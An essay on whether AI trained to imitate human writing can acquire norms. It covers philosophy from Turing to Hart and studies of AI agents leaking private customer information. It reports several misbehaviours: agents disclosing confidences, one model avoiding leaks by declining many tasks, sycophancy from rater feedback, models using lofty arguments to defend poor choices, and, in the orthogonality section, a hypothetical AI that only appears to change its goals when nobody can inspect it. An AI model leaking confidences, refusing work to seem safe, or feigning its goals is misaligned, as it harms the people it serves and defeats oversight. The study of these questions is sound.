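# Can a Machine Trained to Imitate People Acquire Norms and Ethics?

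## What the question asks

People learn how to behave largely by copying others, and they come to regard some of what they copied as right. Philosophers of artificial intelligence have long asked whether a machine can do the same. The question is now also empirical, because the most capable AI systems begin by learning to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of etiquette, law, advice, apology and blame. A system that imitates this writing well will make remarks about right and wrong that a reader cannot tell from a person's. The dispute is over whether such a system has acquired the norms themselves, even in part, or only the way people talk about them.

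### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing asked a version of this question before anyone could test it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a party game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

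Much of the paper answers objections, including the claim that machines may do a great deal but will never do some particular thing. The examples Turing collected include being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and being able to "tell right from wrong". Ethics was therefore part of the question from the start, but Turing replied separately to several of the other examples and not to this one. His general reply was that people judge all machines by the clumsy, single-purpose ones they have met, and that many of these objections are disguised complaints about consciousness. Even if he was right, this leaves open what a machine would have to do to count as telling right from wrong.

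The imitation game is also a poor test of whether a machine has acquired norms. Turing let the players brag about their strength or heroism as much as they liked, since the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". This hardly matters for chess or verse, because typing a good move or poem demonstrates the skill. But a player can describe fluently what a discreet person would do without being discreet. Moral versions of the Turing test have the same problem.

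### Facts, inferences and norms

A machine that learns from human writing might reproduce facts, such as that some medicines spoil in the heat. It might also reproduce inferences, such as concluding that a woman needs a working refrigerator because she keeps one of these medicines at home. And it might reproduce norms, which are standards by which conduct can be right or wrong. Norms can be moral (do not betray a confidence) or conventional (queue in order). A statement of fact is wrong if it doesn't match the world, but when someone breaks a norm, the person is at fault and the norm still holds. Turing similarly distinguished "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, from "laws of behaviour", such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. However many drivers run red lights, they don't refute the rule in the way that one man who didn't squeak would refute the law.

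Acquiring a norm has to mean more than having accurate information about it, though the two are easy to confuse. A machine can store the fact that people in a certain place do not discuss a stranger's illness, just as it can store the boiling point of water. An anthropologist knows the norms of the people she studies as facts of this kind, and she may predict their behaviour very well without living by any of those norms.

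Turing's sketch of a learning machine illustrates that gap. He imagined a machine that stores different kinds of propositions, including established facts, conjectures, theorems, statements made by an authority, and what he called "imperatives". When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine has already stored the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and from the two it derives the imperative to do the homework. It then starts the homework because Turing stipulated that an established imperative automatically triggers the action. Nobody builds that last step into a language model by hand, and much of the debate is about whether training produces it anyway. If Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so this question is separate from how intelligent the model is.

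### Performance, competence, disposition

Moral performance means giving morally appropriate outputs for any reason, while moral competence means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a plan for testing competence in AI, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." For example, a clerk who keeps quiet about a customer's illness because he never read her file has performed well, but to be competent he would have to know about the illness and keep quiet because talking would expose her.

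Other writers define moral competence differently, which causes some needless disputes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. They set no condition on the reasons for acting. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the capacity to identify and evaluate the relevant considerations and reach fitting judgments, and reserves the term "moral agency" for acting on moral reasons and bearing responsibility. A system could be competent in one of these senses but not in another.

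A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where nobody prompts it. Glass is fragile even on a shelf, and a discreet person is discreet even when no secret comes up. One good act is therefore weak evidence of a disposition. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, make the idea measurable by asking for a "coherent policy", meaning choices that stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and that respond to changes in those features.

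Libert and colleagues put nine leading models into three simulated jobs, each ending in a forced choice. In one, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of her budget. The experimenters reworded each scenario five ways without changing anything morally relevant, and separately raised the stakes in five steps. No model held a coherent policy across all three jobs, and in the worst case rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues call what they measure moral competence, but they measure the pattern of choices, not the reasons for them. A model could pass by applying a rule without understanding its point, so the test works better as a minimum requirement for a disposition than as a measure of competence. Three scenarios are few, but a failure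 of this sort is hard to explain away, because nobody would credit a person with a moral view that changed with the phrasing of the question.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run it on a huge body of mostly human writing. At each point in the text, the training program compares the network's probabilities with what the writer actually wrote and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After an immense number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text, including a recipe, a sermon or a blackmail letter, but the corrections themselves don't mark the sermon as better than the letter.

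Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers usually start with chosen examples of good answers, then use ratings or rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes a side effect called sycophancy, in which models come to favour what appeals to the raters over what is true. Some companies also write down their principles and use them to steer training. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the public texts of the AI company Anthropic, finds that the company's own judgments enter early in the process, through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds. If the model is to work as an agent, using tools such as email and a calendar to carry out tasks, developers can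 also reward it for finishing them. The finished model's conduct therefore comes partly from writers at large and partly from what one company approved, and an observer can't tell from a single polite refusal to gossip which of the two produced it.

### The customer's illness

Suppose a company that sells refrigerators has an AI agent answer and resolve its customer emails. One man writes to ask why his order is late. The thread still includes an older exchange in which another customer explains that she is seriously ill, has to keep her medicine cold and needs the next refrigerator in stock. The company gave her the one meant for him. Nobody has mentioned privacy to the agent, and the most complete and reassuring reply to the man would tell him about her illness.

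Researchers who study this norm in AI systems mostly rely on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information flows properly when it respects the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. The woman told the company about her illness to get a refrigerator, and telling the man doesn't serve that purpose. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) breaks such a flow into the kind of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the terms on which it is passed on. Changing any one of these can change whether the flow is proper, so a ban on medical words would not capture the norm.

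Four questions about the agent are worth keeping apart:

- Can it state the norm when asked?
- Does it notice, unprompted, that the norm applies?
- Does it act on the norm when that is costly to its task?
- Does it do so because of what the norm protects?

There is good evidence that models can state moral considerations when asked. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote rubrics for analysing moral cases, and these included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by people. But a request for a moral analysis makes it clear that there is something moral to analyse, and the email contains no such cue.

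Kilov and colleagues object to ready-made test scenarios because these highlight the moral features, so they don't test whether a model can notice them. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models in their experiments beat lay people on the standard vignettes, but several did worse than people when the relevant details were mixed in with irrelevant ones.

In *Capable but Careless*, the experiment closest to the email case, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave fifteen agents everyday errands in a simulated workspace of messages, calendars and to-do lists, which mixed information to pass on with information to keep back. Twelve of the fifteen disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated search had kept the scenarios in which other models slipped, and Goel and Gurevych treat the rates as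 a way to rank agents. Some of the judgments about what was inappropriate are also debatable. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to check a to-do list and message a colleague with what remained, it sent all twelve items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner, as a hurried human assistant might have done.

To try to remedy this, they required the agent to name the recipient and list the norms appropriate to that recipient before writing anything. Nobody told it which items were private. Across three models, average disclosure on attempted tasks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent, and the models completed more of the tasks. Apparently these agents could work out most of what the norm required, but didn't do so until they were instructed to consider it.

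**Giving something up to follow a norm.** The agents in that experiment gave up nothing by being discreet, so it cannot show what happens when keeping the secret means leaving a customer dissatisfied. It does show that an agent can seem discreet by not doing its job, since an agent that never answers the man keeps the woman's secret. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest overall disclosure rates, 18.8 per cent, but it declined 41.9 per cent of the tasks, and its rate on those it attempted was 32.4 per cent.

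Cases where a model has the relevant norm available but discloses private information anyway are more relevant. Shao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4, now an old model, did well on direct questions about what it is acceptable to share, but leaked sensitive information in 25.68 per cent of cases when acting as an agent under an explicit instruction to protect privacy. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) studied four small open models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes separated proper from improper sharing almost perfectly on constructed examples, yet one of the models disclosed private information in 42.5 per cent of 200 role-play scenarios. A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Both results establish a gap between norm and conduct, but they don't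 show that a model stops following a norm because doing so requires it to give up more, which is what the email case would test.

**Acting for the right reason.** Two agents might send the man the same courteous note, with a new delivery date and no explanation. One leaves out the illness because its training made medical words rare in replies to customers. The other leaves it out because mentioning it would expose someone who had confided in the company for a single purpose. Two changes to the case would tell them apart. If the woman herself asks what the company has on file about her health, the first agent will balk, though the second has no reason to. If the file contains no medical words, only her remark that she would rather rent than buy because she does not expect to see another summer, the second agent still has a reason to keep this from the man, but the first does not.

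May proposes much the same method. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system should therefore change its judgment in response to the party but not the day. On present evidence, models respond to such details inconsistently. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) used language models to simulate conversations. The actors gave information to people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also to people who were not entitled to it. Such results are hard to interpret because of the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling a model that reasons morally from one that reproduces the form of moral reasoning. The justifications that models offer do not settle which kind a model is, because *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a comparison of thirteen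 models, found that some used high-minded arguments to defend low-minded choices.

### Who is answering what

Much of the disagreement about machine ethics comes from people answering different questions among these four. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that recent papers have overstated the evidence that models reason badly about morals. May wants to "pump the brakes" on talk of moral expertise in AI, and does not believe that current systems are morally competent. They could both be right about the same model, because the rubric experiment tests which considerations a model can produce on request and leaves open whether it is genuinely competent, while May is asking what the model's answers depend on.

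Scoring verdicts makes this worse. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that most score verdicts on curated scenarios. So when models are reported to do well on ethics tests, they have usually judged cases that someone had already picked out as moral ones. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a catalogue of the skills that evaluators test, at least lists making a moral judgment, standing by it under pressure and carrying it out separately.

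A yes to one of the questions also doesn't guarantee a yes to another. Many discreet people would struggle to state the rule they follow, and an agent could keep the woman's illness secret every time out of something closer to habit than to concern for her. Separating the questions also leaves some disagreements unresolved. Two people might accept every experiment, agree on what the agent would do in each variation of the email case, and still differ over whether it keeps the secret for the woman's sake. One thinks that acting for her sake can only mean responding to the right considerations in the right way, while the other thinks that what happens to her must matter to the agent.

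## Whether being intelligent includes being ethical

Suppose the refrigerator company replaces its email agent with a more intelligent one. Whether this makes the sick customer's secret safer depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Philosophers have used the word, and the related older words "reason" and "wisdom", in two ways. Some take intelligence to be skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are, while others think it includes judging which goals are worth having.

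### Skill at reaching goals

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the narrower view its classic defence in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, but can't supply an aim. Aims come from the passions, his term for desires and feelings generally, and reason is their "slave". People call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when someone picks means that won't work, but Hume thought the mistake then lay in the belief. He concluded that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. He thought that morality depends on sentiment, so a person with this preference would have something wrong with his feelings, though his reasoning might be perfect.

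In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put a similar idea into mathematics. As Müller and Cannon (2021) recount in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they drew on more than seventy existing definitions and arrived at this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

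- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward (a number).
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more: one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.
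- Υ, the sum, is the agent's intelligence.

No general procedure finds the shortest program, so nobody can use this definition as a test. It matters for ethics that the agent's goal is the reward, which the environment sets. An environment that rewards an agent for keeping confidences counts exactly as much as an equally simple one that rewards it for betraying them, and a highly intelligent agent does well in both. Müller and Cannon point out that designs in this tradition give the agent no way to revise its reward.

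### Judging which goals are worth having

In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls this kind of skill cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set. He considers it admirable when the target is noble and mere villainy when the target is base. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but also aims at living well as a whole, and Aristotle holds that nobody can have it without being good. He doesn't think more cleverness would turn into wisdom. He observes that a self-indulgent man may calculate correctly how to get what he wants and so do himself great harm. The right target comes from good character, which people acquire largely by habit.

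Immanuel Kant made the same separation in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He remarked that the instructions a doctor follows to cure a patient and those a poisoner follows to make sure of killing his victim are of equal worth, since each set serves its purpose perfectly. But Kant thought that reason also gives commands that hold whatever a person wants. His test is whether one could will the principle behind an action as a law for everybody. An agent that reveals confidences whenever doing so helps finish a task would fail this test, because if everyone acted on that principle, nobody would confide anything and there would be no confidences left to reveal. For Kant, this would be a failure of reason, and not just of feeling, as Hume would say.

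Part of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means. If it includes good judgment about goals, an intelligent agent is ethical by definition. But a system that could out-plan every human being in pursuit of something terrible would be just as dangerous if we didn't call it intelligent. The substantive question is whether enough skill at reaching goals brings good judgment about them. Aristotle's example of the clever villain suggests that it doesn't, at least in people.

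### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the separation its best-known modern form. He distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from the instrumental goals it pursues as means to them. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.
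2. An agent can use this skill in the service of any final goal.
3. Gaining more of the skill need not change the agent's final goal, even if it brings new beliefs about what is good.
4. Therefore more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

He calls the two "orthogonal" because he pictures them as axes at right angles on a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. His examples include AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

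Bostrom claims only that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and he notes that some would be much harder to build than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers on AI risk treat the mere possibility of intelligent agents with hostile or alien goals as support for a much stronger claim, and so exaggerate how likely such agents are. Bostrom also says that an intelligence copied directly from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model is not a copied brain, but its training material comes from people, so we shouldn't assume that its goals are a random draw from all possible goals. Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI trained on human writing could turn out decent, though its intelligence alone wouldn't explain why.

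### Could an intelligent agent think better of its goals?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, when "intelligence" means instrumental skill. They object to its use in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They say that the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The prediction about losing control is about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence.

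They then try using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. Suppose it means general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. For example, somebody brought up to count sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. A system that surpassed people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too, so it would be false that any goal is compatible with its level of intelligence. If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. Chess programs already play far better than any person, but they contain no information about the world beyond the board.

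In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but thinks it would almost never revise it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser evaluates whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It still has its original goal, so it judges "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal.

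Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser would agree at once, but it would do so for the sake of paperclips, without reasoning its way to anything like a moral discovery.

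When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips had never been its real goal. The real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it came across something worthier. This answer protects the claim that agents keep their final goals, but it allows any change of heart to be redescribed as part of what the agent wanted all along. The claim then no longer predicts much about an agent whose goals nobody has written down. People are such agents, and Häggström says it is open to debate whether they have final goals at all, a doubt that also applies to language models.

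Müller and Cannon's example of human reflection also gives their argument less support than it needs. As they say themselves, people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another one. A man who gives up counting sand has probably been lonely, or has noticed his children growing up without him, and he already cared about things other than sand. A mind with only one goal has no other goal to weigh against it, however intelligent it becomes. So the ability to reflect matters less than having other goals to weigh. An AI trained on human writing is better placed than the paperclip maximiser, because that writing contains almost every goal people have ever weighed against another, but this doesn't settle whether the model adopts any of those goals as its own.

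### Finding moral truth and being moved by it

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have another reason for hope. Better reasoners discover more truths in physics and mathematics, so perhaps they would also discover more moral truths. This hope depends on a sufficiently good reasoner finding these truths and on the discovery changing what it does. Socrates believed something close to the second part, that nobody knowingly does wrong.

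Bostrom replies mainly to the second. If Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, an AI could learn every moral truth and go on making paperclips. But his reply doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or high intelligence might not require having those particular beliefs. A system might also plan extremely well without having anything that corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

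He also considers the hardest case for his view, in which moral facts exist and anyone who fully understands them must be moved to act on them. Even then, he says, an agent might reason very well about means and ends but lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. He compares such an agent to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

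This answer saves the orthogonality thesis by keeping the definition of intelligence narrow. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and moral understanding is surely one of those domains. If understanding moral facts compelled action, a mind that fully understood morality could not also be a paperclip maximiser. The danger would remain, since a system that lacked only moral understanding could still outwit everybody. But on the broad definition, it would no longer be true that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

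Häggström objects to an earlier step in the realist's argument. Müller and Cannon imagine an AI that wants only to win at Go and could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also work out that killing everyone has negative utility, or that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Häggström answers that intelligence involves avoiding false beliefs as well as acquiring true ones, and that greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. To this AI, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, then it is false that killing everyone has negative utility, and a superintelligent player won't believe it.

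But what a sentence means doesn't depend on what the listener wants. An intelligent Go-playing AI could understand what people mean by calling a killing wrong, and agree that it is wrong in that sense, without treating this as a reason to do anything. Häggström also considers readings of the sentence that don't depend on the AI's goal, such as that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. The AI could accept such a claim too. It is still an open question whether accepting it would motivate the AI, because philosophers disagree about whether moral judgment motivates by itself.

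Finding moral considerations is less difficult for language models than using them. The leading models in the rubric experiment already produced most of the considerations that people listed. If greater intelligence alone is to make such models more ethical, it has to change what they do with the considerations they can already produce.

### Intelligence as a shared achievement

All of these arguments start with an agent that already has some amount of intelligence and some goal. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asks instead how anything becomes generally intelligent, and his answer makes ethics look much less like an optional part of intelligence. He defines general intelligence as the ability to solve an open-ended range of problems, and sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust, reliable ability to detect and respond appropriately to the ethically relevant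 features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes.

Railton begins by arguing that a learner has to trust its eyes, ears and memory before it has any evidence that they are reliable, because it would need them to gather the evidence. If it refused, it would learn nothing. It can correct this trust later, when its expectations fail. The same goes for learning from other people. A child who believed nobody until they had proved themselves would never get the experience needed to tell whom to believe. Railton therefore counts the readiness to begin and sustain cooperation as a basic faculty of learning, alongside perception, memory and reasoning.

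Most of what people call individual intelligence also comes from groups. On their own, two-year-old children solve problems about as well as chimpanzees of the same age. But the children will spontaneously join someone in a task that requires different roles and then share the proceeds, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Language, teaching and the accumulated knowledge of generations grow out of this kind of cooperation. Language depends on good faith, because people would stop listening if speakers weren't sincere and helpful often enough. People in a conversation also have to recognise each other as entitled to contribute, work out what the other person means and reply to what concerns them. Railton thinks it is no accident that these norms resemble those of good inquiry and of decent behaviour.

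The learner must also understand other people. Railton appeals to the "Good Regulator Theorem" from control theory, which holds that regulating a system with ideal effectiveness requires a model of it. For anyone living among people, the most important parts of the world to model are other agents, with their own aims, beliefs and mistakes. Modeling them requires representing how things are for somebody else, not only how they look from one's own position, and ethical judgment requires the same ability.

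He finds some support in brain imaging, where moral judgment appears to rely heavily on the brain's default network. The regions in this network are also involved in memory, imagining possible futures and working out what others think, so there is little sign of a separate moral organ. He says it is too early for a definitive picture.

His other evidence comes from polls of students in his ethics lectures about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. About 80 per cent would pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one, but about 75 per cent would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The physical pushing does not seem to explain the difference, since 60 to 70 per cent also thought it wrong to beckon to a man across the track so that he steps in front of the trolley and his body stops it. But 70 to 90 per cent approved of using the same sort of gesture to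 wave the five workers to safety, even though it would unintentionally draw another man to his death.

Railton then asked the students how they would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most said their trust wouldn't change if the roommate had pulled the lever or waved, but 70 to 80 per cent would trust a roommate less for having pushed the man, and they answered almost identically about beckoning. He infers that the students had been asking what kind of person would do such a thing, using the same general understanding of people that they use to predict behavior. He admits that classroom polls are not controlled experiments. If he is right about the students, moral judgment depends on social understanding, but the polls don't establish that social understanding brings moral concern with it.

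Railton's main conclusion is that engineers should let machines acquire ethics much as they acquire language, through long experience of working with others, starting from curiosity and a trust that can be withdrawn. Engineers could remove ethics and leave a machine's intelligence intact if ethics were a set of principles added to a finished intelligence. But if the abilities to respond to evidence and to ethical features have a common basis, removing one might seriously damage the other.

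None of this requires the machine to feel as people do. Without feeling nostalgia, a system could translate a line of French poetry as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" and see why "previous years" would be worse. Governments, companies and universities have no single consciousness, but they make commitments, keep them and hold others to theirs. Railton thinks empathy could consist in modelling what another agent wants and giving those wants "intrinsic weight" in deciding what to do. On this view, for a discreet agent to act for the sick customer's sake, her wish for privacy would have to count directly in its decisions, and not just because complaints are bad for business.

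### Living off other people's trust

Railton anticipates the objection that people who cheat can be intelligent. He cites research connecting psychopathy with poor attention, weak impulse control and bad foresight, but he accepts that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and successful because they exploit the trust of others. He answers that exploiting a community of inquiry is different from building and sustaining one, and that the ultimate aim of AI research is closer to building and sustaining one. He says that no known human society plays trust games mainly by the selfish strategy. A fleet of self-driving cars that share what they learn will also drive better than a fleet in which each car keeps its data to itself for advantage.

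This is persuasive about communities, but it needn't hold for each member. A single cheat among honest people may keep every cognitive benefit of their honesty. Language models are an especially clear case, because a model can learn from text produced by centuries of teaching, candour and good-faith argument without ever having trusted anyone or been trustworthy. It might still need people's cooperation to go on learning. If the refrigerator company's agent spread customers' secrets and the customers found out, they would stop confiding in it. But the man waiting for his order may never mention the illness to anyone, in which case the agent loses nothing by a single indiscretion.

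Another gap in the argument is that the definition of ethical sensitivity combines detecting what matters with responding to it appropriately. Railton gives good reasons to think that an intelligent social agent must detect what other people want, fear and believe, but a confidence trickster must detect these things too. Giving other people's wants intrinsic weight is a further step, and it may benefit an agent only when others can tell whether the agent has taken it. Bostrom allows that an agent that others can inspect might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. An ambitious AI could therefore acquire something like integrity for selfish reasons. But if others can't inspect its goals, it would do just as well by appearing to have changed them.

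Hume raised a harder problem in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among human beings but so weak that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat them gently, but that justice would not apply to them because it depends on mutual advantage. If AI systems became strong enough, human beings would be the weak creatures. Railton expects that even superintelligent machines would find people more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", but he acknowledges that this is speculation. His expectation is least convincing in the case where people would most need protection, when an agent no longer learns anything from them and so has no cooperative reason to spare them.

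Some practical evidence also counts against the idea that removing ethics must damage intelligence. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) accept that more capable models now tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They say that highly capable models that never had this training, or have had it removed, don't show the same agreement. They don't measure whether removing it weakens a model's other abilities, and a model that behaves badly may still detect what is at stake. But if capable models can lose their good conduct and remain capable, then the part of ethical sensitivity that people most care about is easier to remove than Railton hoped. His argument would then be stronger as a claim about how to raise trustworthy machines than as a guarantee that intelligent ones will be trustworthy.

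### The norms in inference

The question assumes that norms are separate from facts and inference. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, gave a reason to doubt this in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that when we say someone knows something, we do more than describe the state they are in. We also place that state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and others can ask them to. A thermometer responds reliably to cold but can't justify its reading.

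Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later work. He compares a person who says "That's red" with a parrot trained to make the same sounds in front of red things. The parrot only makes a noise at the right time, while the person commits herself to the thing being coloured and is no longer entitled to call it green all over. Other speakers keep track of what she is committed and entitled to say, and may challenge her if she breaks these commitments. Likewise, someone who agrees that the sick woman's medicine must stay cold and that her refrigerator has failed, but denies for no reason that the medicine is in danger, has done something a reasoner ought not to do.

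If this is right, no machine can master inference and lack norms altogether. But this doesn't help settle whether language models have any norms. An optimist can argue that models draw good inferences and so must already have some. A sceptic can use the same premise to argue that a system which merely continues text in likely ways isn't really inferring, since it has no commitments to keep. One can also reject the premise by saying that a "correct" inference is just one that preserves truth, and that no "ought" applies until someone wants true beliefs.

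Even if all of this is true, more is needed to reach moral norms. A blackmailer may reason correctly from the woman's illness to the sum her family would pay to keep it quiet. He accepts everything his premises commit him to and still wrongs her. Perhaps taking part in reasoning requires treating other people as entitled to challenge what one says, which is a modest kind of respect. But the blackmailer may listen carefully to the family's objections, concede the good ones, and still raise the amount he demands.

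The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from consistency more directly. He argued that anyone who acts must regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary, and so must claim a right to them. Since they claim this right simply because they are agents, they must grant it to every other agent or contradict themselves. Myers and Everett mention a proposal that AI systems would converge on morality for this reason. The argument is weakest where it moves from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs to protect her king and must admit that her opponent has the same need, but she can attack his king without contradicting herself. Consistency requires an agent to recognise that others have reasons of their own, but something more is needed to make those reasons count for the agent. Hume looked for it in feeling, and Kant in reason itself.

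### What people expect

Many people would probably expect the company's more intelligent agent to be the more ethical one. Myers and Everett investigated this in nine preregistered studies, four of them pilots, with mostly British participants. They report 3,895 participants in total, although the samples listed for the separate studies add up to 3,913. In the five main studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected him or it to be.

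In one study, 695 people read about a man or an AI that experts had found to be either extremely high or very low in a single trait, such as intelligence or morality. They rated the highly intelligent ones as more moral and the highly moral ones as more intelligent. In another study, 739 people first rated a man or an AI that was very low in one trait, then read about a breakthrough that drastically raised it. A rise in intelligence alone increased the moral ratings, more for the AI than for the man.

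These participants might have been using "intelligence" in Aristotle's broad sense. So in the next two studies, with 353 and 362 people, Myers and Everett told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve whatever goal the man or the AI was working towards. They also divided morality into moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgments) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). Participants rated more intelligent agents higher on both. When an unintelligent agent became superintelligent, expected moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI, a large effect, and by 0.56 for the man, a moderate one. In a final study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how much the breakthrough would change each quality, and participants again expected both to increase.

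The participants therefore seem to reject something like the orthogonality thesis, even when "intelligence" has the meaning Bostrom gives it. But the experiments may make this rejection look stronger than it is. In the breakthrough studies, the AI begins with very low intelligence. People may doubt that such a system can be concerned about anything, and give it a higher rating once it seems capable of concern. They could do this because they think morality requires intelligence, without thinking that intelligence guarantees morality. Myers and Everett suggest varying intelligence and morality together in future work, partly to find out whether people think intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for morality.

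In the final study, participants expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across all nine studies, the effect of intelligence on perceived danger was inconsistent. Myers and Everett worry most about the trust, because people who believe that greater intelligence alone makes a system behave better may stop asking for the safety training that currently makes it behave well.

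## Whether norms can be learned from examples

If intelligence doesn't make a machine behave well, the machine has to acquire norms some other way. Railton wanted machines to learn ethics much as they learn a language, and a language model has already processed accounts of more human conduct than any person could witness. But examples of what people did don't by themselves show what people should do.

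### Habits and norms

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a group whose members usually go to the cinema on Saturday nights with one whose men take off their hats in church. Someone who only counted how often people did each thing would find the same sort of regularity in both. But nobody minds if a man stays at home on Saturday, whereas if he keeps his hat on in church, people frown or tell him to take it off, and they think they are entitled to. For Hart, a group has a norm when its members treat a pattern of behaviour as a standard for everyone, themselves included, and criticise departures from it.

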